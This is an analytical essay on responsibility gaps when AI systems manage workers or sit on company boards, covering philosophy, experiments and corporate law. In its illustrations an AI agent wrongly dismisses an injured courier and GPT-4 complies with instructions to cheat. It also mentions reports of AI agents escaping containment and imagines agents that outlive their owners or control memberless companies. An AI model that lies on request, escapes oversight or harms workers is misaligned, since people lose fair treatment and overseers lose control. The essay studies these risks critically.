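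Sparrow replies that this treats smart weapons as if they were dumb ones. If the officer is responsible only because the weapon is unpredictable, it is hard to see what its supposed ability to choose targets adds. This does not seem to answer the point about the dog, which also chooses whom to bite. We may blame the owner less if the dog was well trained and had never bitten anyone, but mainly because he took care rather than because the dog acted independently.

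The difficult cases are therefore those in which the deployer was careful. Suppose Marek's firm had tested the agent for months, forbidden it to use health information and given couriers a quick appeal, and the agent had still dismissed him because of another pattern nobody expected. The firm took a risk, but perhaps a reasonable one. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that nobody is culpable in such cases, which they compare to a bridge collapsing even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution. They think this is morally acceptable as long as the technology lowers overall risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as possible.

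Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable care for AI is. Engineers have long experience with bridges and agreed standards for building them, while nobody has comparable experience with AI managers. The objection is a good one, but it hardly excuses a firm. If nobody yet knows how to deploy an AI manager safely, that is a reason to give it less power, and a firm that goes ahead anyway knowingly takes the larger risk. This reply probably covers most cases at present. It will cover fewer as firms learn what careful deployment involves and some of them do it.

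### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in war, but they think a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to take responsibility for whatever the machines do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. On this view, responsibility does not always require control over the act. The view also weakens Sparrow's objection that blaming the commander would be unfair, because she accepted responsibility and could have refused it.

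Ministers do something similar when they resign over a civil servant's blunder. In Marek's firm, a named director could accept responsibility for every dismissal by the agent before it was allowed to dismiss anyone. Marek would then know whom to ask. A director who expected to answer for hundreds of dismissals would also have a strong reason to test the agent and limit its power before anything went wrong.

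The director cannot become blameworthy for a decision she could neither foresee nor prevent merely by agreeing to take the blame. Someone who makes the same offer over another person's lie does not become the liar. The director can take on duties to explain, apologise and put things right, and she deserves blame if she neglects them. Accepting responsibility in advance therefore closes most of the gap in accountability but leaves the gap in culpability roughly unchanged.

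Champagne and Tonkens rightly require the person who accepts responsibility to have high standing, because a firm could otherwise pay someone with no influence to sign. The signature is worth very little to Marek if the signer cannot refuse to deploy the system, cannot change it and has little to lose.

### Blaming the company itself

Another candidate is the company. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right and can be responsible for what they do. Their argument starts from the fact that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose that three managers may dismiss a courier only if he was persistently late and had received a warning:

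| | Persistently late? | Warned? | Dismiss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three managers agree that a courier should be dismissed if he was late and had been warned, but not otherwise. Two think he was late and two think he was warned, but only one thinks both, so a majority opposes dismissal. If the group follows the majority on all three questions, it contradicts itself. To be consistent, it needs a procedure that sometimes overrules most of its members on some question. If it votes only on the two conditions, for example, it will dismiss the courier even though two of the managers would have kept him. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view is not simply the sum of its members' views. They think a group is responsible if it faces a morally significant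 choice, has the capacity and evidence to judge the options, and controls which one it takes.

This reply accepts that no individual may have had enough control or foresight, but holds that the company did. It fits Marek's case well, because the firm had his injury report and could have kept the agent away from such data or required someone to check. The reply does not depend on how the law treats the company's acts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less hopeful. They count corporations among the causes of culpability gaps because corporations have "no soul to blame and no body to kick". If they are right that a company cannot deserve blame, we can still criticise and sanction it, but people will still want a culprit.

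A company with no human managers presents a deeper problem. In ordinary companies, people supply the capacity for moral judgment. They can notice that a procedure is cruel and argue for changing it. If software fills every such role, the company can judge right and wrong only if the software can. Either AI systems are capable of moral judgment, which contradicts the third premise, or a company made up of them is not a responsible agent and the gap reappears at the level of the company. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares companies with AI systems because both can pursue goals in ways that no individual human controls. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows why group agency is a weaker answer for fully automated firms than for firms that still include people.

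### Doing without a culprit

Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as asking for reasons, judging character and imposing sanctions, and that at least some of them remain available when a machine causes harm. We can question the people who built and deployed the machine, and we can correct or restrict the machine itself. On his view, the argument for a gap fails because it treats responsibility as a single thing that is either present or absent.

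Tigard is right that people can respond to harm in many ways without finding a culprit. But correcting an AI agent is closer to repairing it than to blaming it. Marek might be glad that the corrected agent will not dismiss the next injured courier and still think that somebody owes him an apology. If nobody does, one of the practices that mattered to him no longer applies to anyone, whatever happens to the others.

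In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022), Peter Königs criticises defenders of the gap for not saying clearly enough when gaps arise. He also argues that even where they do arise, it is unclear why we should worry about them, and he rejects both the argument from bad consequences and Sparrow's argument from the ethics of war. This is an objection to the claim that somebody ought to be responsible, not to the first three premises. If an AI manager treated workers more fairly than human managers do, and its victims received prompt compensation, it would be strange to reject it only because nobody deserved blame for its remaining mistakes.

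That seems correct, but the comparison may change over time. People are careful partly because they expect others to blame them, so a firm in which nobody can be blamed may slowly become worse at preventing mistakes. We need evidence to know whether this happens, but philosophers on both sides have tended to assume the answer.

Danaher later went further than Königs and argued that some gaps are welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. Whoever makes such a choice may carry guilt and blame for it, even if she chose as well as anyone could. If a machine makes the choice, nobody has to carry them. A manager who must dismiss one of two equally good employees, each with a family to support, might be grateful to be spared the choice.

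A manager's discomfort about layoffs also protects employees, because she may look for savings elsewhere or ask whether anyone has to go. If a machine can make the choice without troubling anyone's conscience, the firm may decide more often that layoffs are necessary. Danaher's argument for handing such choices to machines is strongest where the choice is unavoidable and nobody can make it well, and many layoffs do not meet those conditions. It is also worrying that the manager gets the relief while the worker bears the loss.

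### Whether the chain must end at a person

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) think that organisations create these gaps by bad design and can avoid them. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, they argue that public bureaucracies must assign all responsibility for their results to human moral agents, who need both discretion and an aversion to punishment. They need discretion because we should not blame people who had no choice, and an aversion to punishment because bureaucracies use reward and penalty to keep their members to their duties.

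According to Schmitz and Bryson, software fails the second requirement even if developers train it to respond to incentives. An operator can switch off a program's response to penalties, or delete its memory of them, almost instantly, whereas people cannot choose to stop caring about their freedom or their job. This is a firmer basis than Sparrow's for denying that AI is a moral agent, because it does not require settling whether machines can suffer. Treating software as responsible creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have blamed the wrong thing. Headlines about an AI boss that fired a worker are a mild example.

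Schmitz and Bryson add that we cannot fairly blame a person for results she cannot check. They are optimistic about checking, because a person can often verify what a system produces without understanding how it works. If software marks the disputed points in two documents, for example, an official can read the documents and see whether it marked the right ones. A dismissal is much harder to check. No document shows whether dismissing Marek was fair, so a reviewer would have to look at his record, hear his side and weigh the alternatives, which is most of a manager's work. The framework may be right for such decisions, but it removes much of the saving that made the AI manager attractive.

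The officials in Schmitz and Bryson's framework work in government and answer to elected politicians, who answer to voters. In a company, the responsible human ultimately answers to directors and owners, who may accept a system that treats workers badly if it saves money. Naming a responsible human therefore protects workers less in a company, unless someone outside it can hold that person to account.

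Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that there may be "no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human". An agent may rely on a language model from one company, tools from several others and information that changes by the minute, so its effective design varies from request to request. Burgess wrote in August 2026, after reports that AI agents had escaped their containment.

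Burgess assigns responsibility in such a chain using what he calls the Downstream Principle, under which whoever receives an offer, a request or a recommendation is responsible for accepting it. If the language model recommends ending Marek's contract, the agent that acts on the recommendation is responsible for doing so, since it could have refused. Burgess still holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible for it. He also imagines that we might treat agents first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals.

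The principle helps to find where a decision arose, but this is causal responsibility, which a faulty brake can also have. Calling the agent responsible in that sense does not show that it deserves blame. The principle also suits employment less well than it suits services that people can decline, because Marek, at the end of the chain, cannot refuse his own dismissal.

Burgess largely answers a different question from Schmitz and Bryson, so their papers conflict less than they may seem to. Burgess says an investigator may find no human behind a particular decision. Schmitz and Bryson say the organisation should have decided beforehand which human would answer for it. If Burgess is right that some decisions can't be traced to a person, that is a further reason to name someone in advance, as his own rule about owners does. They disagree about the future, because Schmitz and Bryson think a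 digital system can never be the one to answer.

An AI agent may not even have an owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a search for the responsible person will fail. They propose giving such agents a limited legal personhood so that a court could seize their money or halt their software. Maritime law offers a precedent, since a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious.

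Seizing an agent's account might compensate the victim, but it would not make the agent morally responsible, just as arresting a ship does not make the ship feel guilty. Leibo and colleagues would reject this distinction between compensation and moral responsibility, because they regard every form of personhood as a status that communities confer for practical reasons. Even on practical grounds, their remedy should be a last resort, because a firm that could have its AI manager held responsible in its place would have an obvious reason to do so.

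### What delegation does to honesty and blame

Experiments can test one assumption in this debate, that people behave just as well when they act through a machine. The best evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying.

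Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how people instructed it. Some wrote explicit rules about what to report for each roll. Others chose the data on which the machine would train, which contained more or less honest reports. A third group only set a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit. The share who were honest fell sharply as the instructions became vaguer:

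| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95 per cent |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | About 75 per cent |
| Chose its training data | About half |
| Set it a general goal | About 12 to 16 per cent |

The pattern held whether participants had to delegate or could choose to. A likely explanation is that people dislike lying or explicitly ordering a lie, but are much less troubled by asking for profit and letting the machine decide how to make it.

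People also wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. They did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans, but machines complied much more often. In the die task, about four in ten human agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully, compared with more than nine in ten for GPT-4. In a task about reporting income for tax, the shares were about a quarter for humans and six in ten for GPT-4. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The goal-setting result depends on human behaviour, so better models would not necessarily change it.

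This counts against the claim that nobody can foresee what a learning system will do. Participants who set the machine to maximise profit could not say exactly which numbers it would report, but they had a good idea that it would lie. Their lack of detailed foresight was partly their own choice, and it does not excuse them. The same may be true of a manager who asks an agent for lower costs and prefers not to know how it achieves them. However, the participants were doing short online tasks for small sums, with no career or workforce to think about. The effect probably runs in the same direction in real firms, but the exact percentages will differ.

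Other experiments suggest that the public blames people less when a machine is involved. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies in which participants read about a company whose hiring favoured men. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a human had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible. This was apparently because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. The effect also appeared among people who worked in technology, so ignorance of how algorithms work is unlikely to explain all of it.

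People in those studies only had to state their opinions, but in the laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), participants could punish each other. There, too, people who had delegated a harmful decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who had delegated it to another person. Neither result shows that the deployer deserves less blame. A woman rejected because of her sex loses the job whether an algorithm or a recruiter rejects her, and the company chose which of them would read her application.

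## Who may legally run a company, and what duties come with it

Schmitz and Bryson want organisations to decide in advance which human will answer for their results. Company law already requires something like this at the top of a firm. A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court, but somebody has to make its decisions. A large firm has too many shareholders to do this themselves, and most know little about the business, so they elect a board of directors. Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* lists this delegation to a board among five features that companies share worldwide. The others are separate legal personality, transferable shares, ownership by investors, and limited liability, which means that owners lose no more than they invested if the company cannot pay its debts.

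The board has authority over everything except the most fundamental decisions, which stay with the shareholders. It usually delegates the day-to-day running of the business and supervises the people who do it. It also appoints and replaces the chief executive and approves the accounts and the largest transactions.

Directors manage other people's money, so they might neglect it or take it for themselves. The duty of care requires a director to inform herself and to give each decision the attention a reasonable person in her position would. The duty of loyalty requires her to put the company's interests before her own. A director who breaks these duties may have to compensate the company personally. A British court can also ban her from running any company for up to 15 years if her conduct shows that she is unfit for the job.

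These penalties work only on someone who has money and a career to lose. Möslein adds that the duty to act honestly and in good faith assumes human beliefs and incentives, so it fits software badly. An AI director would have no personal financial interests, but its conduct would depend on whoever trained it, wrote its instructions and ran its servers. Any of them could have interests opposed to the company's, and a duty of loyalty that applied only to the software would not bind them.

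### Which posts the law reserves for humans

Most large American companies register in Delaware. Section 141(b) of the state's General Corporation Law requires a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", which means a human being rather than a legal person such as a company. Legislators wrote rules like this to keep other companies off the board, but the wording also excludes software.

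British law is looser, since section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only "at least one director who is a natural person", so the other directors can be companies. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule that would require every director to be a natural person, with some exceptions, but no government brought it into force for at least a decade. In India, section 149 of the Companies Act 2013 requires a board "consisting of individuals as directors". At least one of them must have stayed in the country for 182 days of the financial year, so the authorities can normally find at least one director.

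An AI system cannot hold any of these positions, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person. In Britain, however, a company could sit on another company's board and vote as its software recommended, provided both companies also had a human director. The statute does not specify how much those human directors must decide, and some people make a living as directors in name only of hundreds of companies they barely know. Requiring a human director therefore guarantees that a court can find one, but not that this person made the decisions.

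The rules for posts below the board are often less strict. Section 142 of the Delaware law, which covers officers such as the chief executive, does not repeat the words "natural person". Indian law, however, defines a company's "manager" as an individual. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) describes American law as requiring natural persons to manage corporations but allowing legal persons to manage other firms, such as partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs).

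An LLC gives its owners, called members, limited liability and lets them arrange its management almost freely in a contract called an operating agreement. In Delaware, that agreement can even eliminate the manager's duties of care and loyalty, though it must keep a basic contractual duty of good faith and fair dealing. Someone who wants software to run a business therefore has much more freedom in an LLC than in a corporation. The software still cannot be the manager in its own name, but the manager can be another company that does whatever the software recommends.

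### From an observer in Hong Kong to a board member in Kazakhstan

Möslein writes that VITAL, an algorithm used by the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures, was not a director under Hong Kong law. The press reported in 2014 that the firm had given VITAL a seat on its board and a vote on investments, but the human directors treated it as a member with "observer status". It did not at first have an equal vote on all financial decisions, and someone at the firm admitted that it was not yet what people would call AI. VITAL helped the firm approve two investments, one in drug discovery and one in cancer treatment.

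An observer can attend meetings and give advice without a vote, so a company can appoint a software observer without any change in the law. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the lawyer Ospanov (2025) mentions a later example, Aiden Insight, an "AI observer" that follows board discussions at International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi and offers analysis as they happen.

Kazakhstan went further and put an AI system on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which holds the state's stakes in oil, railway and energy companies. The government, the fund's only shareholder, appointed the system, called SKAI, on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM and analyses the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's chief executive at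 the time, Nurlan Zhakupov, called the appointment "a quantum leap". International coverage, such as *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025), repeated that SKAI had a vote.

SKAI's first board meeting was in October 2025. The government's account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), mentions SKAI's voting rights but does not describe a vote. At the meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent in nine months, from 411 to 721 billion tenge. A finance officer who was not on the board could have reported the same figures.

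Official documents differ on what kind of member SKAI is. Ospanov cites a September 2025 notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) stating that SKAI had joined as an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including four independent directors, but all four are human and SKAI appears only as a "member". In December, KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) put the board at "eight people", which matches the fund's list only if SKAI is counted as one of them.

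*Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a June 2026 draft prospectus for listing the fund's railway company in Hong Kong, gives the most cautious description of SKAI. It calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis", lists it separately from the four independent directors and does not mention a vote. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which may explain why its wording is more careful than that of the fund's press office.

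### Whether SKAI's seat is legal

Under Kazakhstan's joint-stock company law, "an individual only may be a member of the board of directors". The same article forbids directors from transferring their functions to anyone else. The law applies to the fund unless the special law on the fund provides otherwise.

The fund believes the special law does. When an association of minority shareholders, QAMS, questioned the appointment, the fund cited a provision that its board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov replies that this provision lets the shareholder choose the directors but does not change who is eligible. If it did, the government could also elect a company to the board, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow. His argument seems right, since a power to choose directors does not normally include a power to ignore the qualifications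 for the post.

The country's financial regulator agreed with the critics. *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (TASS, 2026) quotes its reply, which QAMS published in January. The regulator wrote that the rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it, and that an independent director needs professional judgment and personal responsibility. It also noted that the fund's governance code contains nothing about using AI. QAMS also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment, but SKAI was still on the board in the June draft.

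One reason may be that hardly anyone has both the right and the wish to go to court. A director can challenge a decision that broke the required procedure, but only if she was absent or voted against it. A shareholder can challenge a decision that violates the law and harms the shareholder or the company, but the fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. Investors who buy the fund's bonds, or shares in its subsidiaries, are not its shareholders. In Bovens's terms, the law sets a standard for the board, but no forum is likely to apply it. Ospanov suggests that these investors ask the fund and the authorities to confirm formally that decisions in which SKAI took part are lawful. He advises investors who enter into transactions with the fund's group to consider getting written promises of compensation in case such a decision is annulled on procedural grounds.

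SKAI would also have great difficulty qualifying as an independent director, even if it were human. The law defines an independent director as someone who, among other things, has no affiliation with the company, does not work under its officials and is not a civil servant. The government appointed SKAI, the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns its language model, and the system runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio that the board supervises.

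It is also hard to say exactly what holds SKAI's board seat. Samruk-Kazyna's account of its digital projects uses the name SKAI for a family of AI assistants, in areas such as industrial safety and human resources. The model behind a name can also change. Luna's employer changed the model behind Luna at least twice in about four months. If Samruk-Kazyna replaced the model behind SKAI, the minutes would list the same director, although a different system would be voting.

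### Whether SKAI's vote has decided anything

The best evidence comes from a government briefing in January 2026, reported in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына* (2026). Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings. Each meeting had three to seven items, so SKAI had considered between 18 and 42 in total. It wrote an opinion on each item and voted in favour of practically all of them, "like the other members".

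If the human directors agreed, each decision would have been the same without SKAI. For most of that period the board had six human members, because one had left the day before SKAI joined and his successor did not arrive until 20 December. Each director has one vote, and a decision normally needs a simple majority of those attending. With all six humans present, SKAI could have changed a result only if they had split three against three. Nobody has reported such a split. "Practically all" allows for a few exceptions, but the official did not describe any.

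Media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that SKAI "does not have a decisive vote". That fits the evidence about its influence so far. If its appointment were valid, however, he would be wrong about its formal position, because the law gives every director an equal vote. The minutes must record how each member voted on each item, so the fund could settle the matter by publishing them.

Ospanov, the lawyer, asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes by post instead of meeting, and whether the ballot would count towards the quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. Someone also has to upload the documents and set up SKAI's participation in meetings. If the people doing these tasks in effect exercise the director's functions, they may breach the rule against transferring those functions. Otherwise, it is unclear who exercises them, since the law does not recognise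 SKAI as a person who could.

Late in 2026, the fund's human leaders faced consequences that SKAI cannot face. In November, the Kazakh weekly Ак Жайык reported that investigators were looking into several officials and that the fund would get a new head. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Kassymbek took over on 1 December as President Tokayev called for major reform. Whatever the investigations concern, officials can be made to answer questions and lose their jobs. Investigators could read SKAI's written opinions and question its operators, but they could not make SKAI itself fear the outcome.

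### A company with no members

SKAI sits alongside human directors. In two articles from 2014 and 2015, the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how somebody could create a company with no humans in it at all. His method uses the freedom that American law gives to LLCs, and it has four steps:

1. A person founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must act as a particular AI system decides.
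3. She transfers the system to the company, together with the money and equipment it needs.
4. She leaves the company, which now has no members.

If this works, the company survives her departure and can still own property, sign contracts and sue. The operating agreement binds the company, and the AI system determines what the agreement requires, so the system controls a legal person without becoming one. For most practical purposes, that control would give the system much of what legal personhood would.

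The fourth step is the weakest because a uniform act that many states have used as a model dissolves an LLC once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern argued that the founder can switch this rule off in the operating agreement because it is not on the act's list of rules that an agreement may not change. A variant avoids the problem by having two companies own each other, so that each always has a member.

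One objection is that legislators allowed companies to go without members temporarily so that a business could survive the death of its last owner, not so that it could operate without owners forever. The lawyer Matthew Scherer criticised Bayern's reading of the statutes in 2018, and a judge might well prefer the narrower interpretation. It would be strange if legislators had made one of the largest changes ever to company law by leaving a dissolution rule off a list. But courts often enforce what a statute provides, even for uses legislators never imagined, so the founder might win.

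Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted that the method works and thought this was dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled solely by software would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies whose people can be arrested. Governments would struggle to stop these companies because they often do not know who controls the ones they register. A company could also move its registration to a more permissive jurisdiction, and some governments compete for registration fees.

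In practice, such a company would still depend on people. Banks normally want to know which human controls a company before they open an account for it, and suppliers may refuse to deal with a company that nobody represents. People can also exploit a business that runs without supervision. Möslein gives the example of The DAO, an investment fund that ran on computer code. Hackers drained a third of its money in 2016.

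Bayern's company poses a problem for accountability. A claimant could sue it and perhaps seize its assets, but nobody inside it would have to explain what it did or bear any consequences for it. The founder might still have to answer for how she set it up, if someone could find her. After a few years and several changes of software, though, it would become difficult to connect her actions to the company's.

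### A proposed ban in Ohio

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill introduced by Representative Thad Claggett, would prohibit AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. It would also declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood and the right to marry or own property. The owner or user of a system would be responsible for harm it caused and would have to maintain "proper oversight and control" wherever the system could foreseeably affect people's welfare.

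Since American corporations already need human directors, the ban would matter mainly for officers, for LLCs and for whatever counts as a "similar role", which the bill does not define. The bill's definition of AI covers any software that can imitate human learning or problem solving, so a court might have to decide whether an AI shop manager like Luna, or even a program that draws up rotas, holds a banned role. A company could avoid the ban by giving a human the title and letting the software decide. Some employers of the workers Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed effectively did this. The oversight duty would still apply to such a company, so the duty is more useful than the ban.

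The bill might also fail to stop Bayern's company. An AI system could not own property in Ohio, but in Bayern's scheme the LLC owns everything. A court would have to decide whether an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a system's decisions gives that system a post. The bill counts companies among the possible "owners" of an AI system, so the owner responsible for the harm could be the LLC with no members. Requiring every company to have at least one human whom the authorities can find would deal with this more directly.

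By August 2026 a House committee had held three hearings on the bill but had not recorded a vote, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*. The bill's supporters included the Alliance for Secure AI, while TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed it. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the legislative session ends at the close of 2026. Between 2022 and 2024, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals, bodies of water and other things. Those laws resemble only part of the Ohio bill, because they do not mention directors or managers.

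### Whether the law should allow AI directors

In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) proposes that American corporations should be free to appoint AI systems and organisations as directors alongside humans. He argues that AI directors could benefit companies in ways that humans cannot, that the usual justifications for requiring directors to be natural persons fail, and that allowing companies to choose fits American ideals such as freedom of contract.

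The first reason has some merit. A human director may receive several hundred pages a few days before a meeting, and she may hesitate to contradict a chief executive who is also a friend. Software can read every page and has no friendships. But it doesn't need a vote to provide these benefits. As a non-voting observer, it can summarise the papers and object to the chief executive's plan just as well, and the humans can then decide whether the objection is right. Supporters of AI directors therefore need to show what a company gains from the vote itself, and SKAI's record provides little evidence of such a gain.

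Freedom of contract is a good argument among shareholders, who can sell their shares if they dislike the board. It is weaker for workers and people the company harms, since they did not choose its directors. Both groups benefit from the natural-person rule because it gives the company at least one decision-maker who can be shamed, questioned and banned.

A better argument for Daeenabi's side is that Britain already accepts companies as directors, though they have no more conscience than software does. The comparison is limited because a company that sits on a board has assets a court can seize and must have a human director of its own. If an AI director had neither, the other directors would be left to compensate the company for a bad decision the software had voted for.

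Rhee goes further than Daeenabi in that he thinks an AI system could become a legal person and manage a firm in its own name. But he is more cautious about the conditions. The system would first have to acquire self-awareness, agency and an intelligence of its own. Even then, he would allow AI managers only in private firms other than corporations, because corporations tend to be larger and can do more damage. He would also require federal registration and reporting, enough capital to justify limited liability, and rules for removing an AI manager.

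Rhee makes the proposal depend on whether AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool. This is a fair test, and nothing in the trials so far suggests that AI passes it. Andon Market lost money, and its staff had to remind Luna of its own handbook. Perhaps better systems will pass, but a firm can get most of the value of a very capable system while a human keeps the formal authority. Removing the human would then save only what that person costs, which is little for a board that meets a few times a year. The saving would be much larger for managers below the board, who work every day, and the law reserves fewer of those posts for humans.

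A further objection is that hundreds of boards could appoint the same language model. Human directors make different mistakes because they have different backgrounds, but a single flaw in a shared model could lead all of those boards into the same bad decision. The model's developer would also have influence over all of them that no human director could legally have. Competition law in the United States already restricts one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors. Lawmakers would need an equivalent rule for models before they could safely allow models to vote as directors.

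### What human directors owe when software does the work

Most firms that automate their management will probably keep a human board and let AI work beneath it. Delaware law makes this easy because it requires only that a corporation's business be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors may delegate almost all of it. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system does not clearly fall into any of these groups. Directors are probably still protected if they rely on a report that an officer wrote using AI, unless they have reason to doubt the report, but their protection is less certain if they rely directly on an AI system's output.

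Directors cannot simply approve whatever reaches them. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a short oral presentation. A board that approved an AI system's plan to dismiss a thousand people just as quickly would take a similar risk. That risk is smaller now, because in 1986 Delaware let companies exempt their directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most large companies have done so, but the exemption cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith.

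The duty of oversight is important because Delaware courts treat it as part of the duty of loyalty. It comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Employees of a healthcare company had made illegal payments to doctors who referred patients, and the company had paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. The court thought the directors were probably not liable, but it held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about such wrongdoing reaches them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they make no attempt to set up a system of reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the information it provides.

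Claimants rarely win these cases, since they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. But some recent claims have survived the first stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had given people listeria and killed three of them. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, the most important legal risk for a company that makes only ice cream. Boeing's directors settled a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

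In 2023 a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The case concerned the former head of human resources at McDonald's, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The ruling matters for algorithmic management because the person closest to a system that hires and dismisses people is more likely to be an officer than a director. A firm that replaced its head of human resources with software would also remove one of the people who owe this duty.

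Suppose Marek's courier firm is a Delaware corporation and that dismissing a worker for reporting an injury is illegal where he works. For a firm that manages thousands of couriers by software, unlawful dismissal is a central risk, as listeria was for Blue Bell. The directors might breach their duty of oversight if they never arranged to hear about such dismissals. They would more clearly breach it if complaints from injured couriers reached them every quarter and they did nothing. To be safe, they would probably need to know which decisions the software makes, receive regular figures on complaints and reversed decisions, and give somebody the power to stop the software.

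The duty leaves large gaps for workers. It mainly concerns breaches of the law, and courts are reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a huge cyberattack, partly because the claimants could not show that the company had broken the law. A board might therefore face no liability for an AI manager that was harsh and erratic but broke no law. The directors also owe the duty to the company, so shareholders sue on its behalf and any damages go to it. Marek would receive nothing from such a case, though the fear of one might have led the board to look into his dismissal. Whether he could claim against the company is a separate question.

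After a single trader's concealed losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, a British court disqualified three of its former directors. It held that directors may delegate functions and trust the people who perform them, but must still supervise those people and know enough about the business to do so. The same reasoning should apply to software, perhaps more strictly, because a human subordinate who notices a problem may tell the board without being asked, whereas Luna excused an employee's lateness 17 times without raising it with anyone.

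Martin Petrin thinks such rules will gradually become less important. In *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), he expected AI first to assist directors and then to replace them, until a single system does the work of a whole board and perhaps of the managers below it. Company law controls directors largely by asking whether a particular person was careless or disloyal. As people make fewer decisions, that question will have an answer less often, so personal fault will matter less inside the company. The pressure to behave well would then have to come from other sources, such as the company's own liability and its insurers.

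Petrin is probably right about individual decisions. No director will be at fault for a dismissal that she never heard of and could not have expected. But the oversight cases already concern something more general. Blue Bell's directors were accused of having no way to find out that the company's ice cream was contaminated. Directors who hand management to AI still choose the system, decide how much power it has and determine what they hear about it, and they can be at fault in each of these choices. Petrin's prediction would come fully true only if lawmakers also let software replace the last human director.

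## When an AI agent's act counts as the company's act

If directors' personal fault matters less as AI takes over management, people harmed by an AI manager will mostly have to claim against the company. A company can't act or know anything by itself, so courts apply rules of attribution to treat certain people's acts and knowledge as the company's. Judges developed these rules for human staff, and most legal systems have not yet adapted them to AI agents.

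### How a company answers for people

In contract law, whether an act counts as the company's usually depends on authority. If a shop manager orders 500 candles that nobody needs, the shop must still pay for them if it gave her the power to place such orders or led the supplier to believe she had it.

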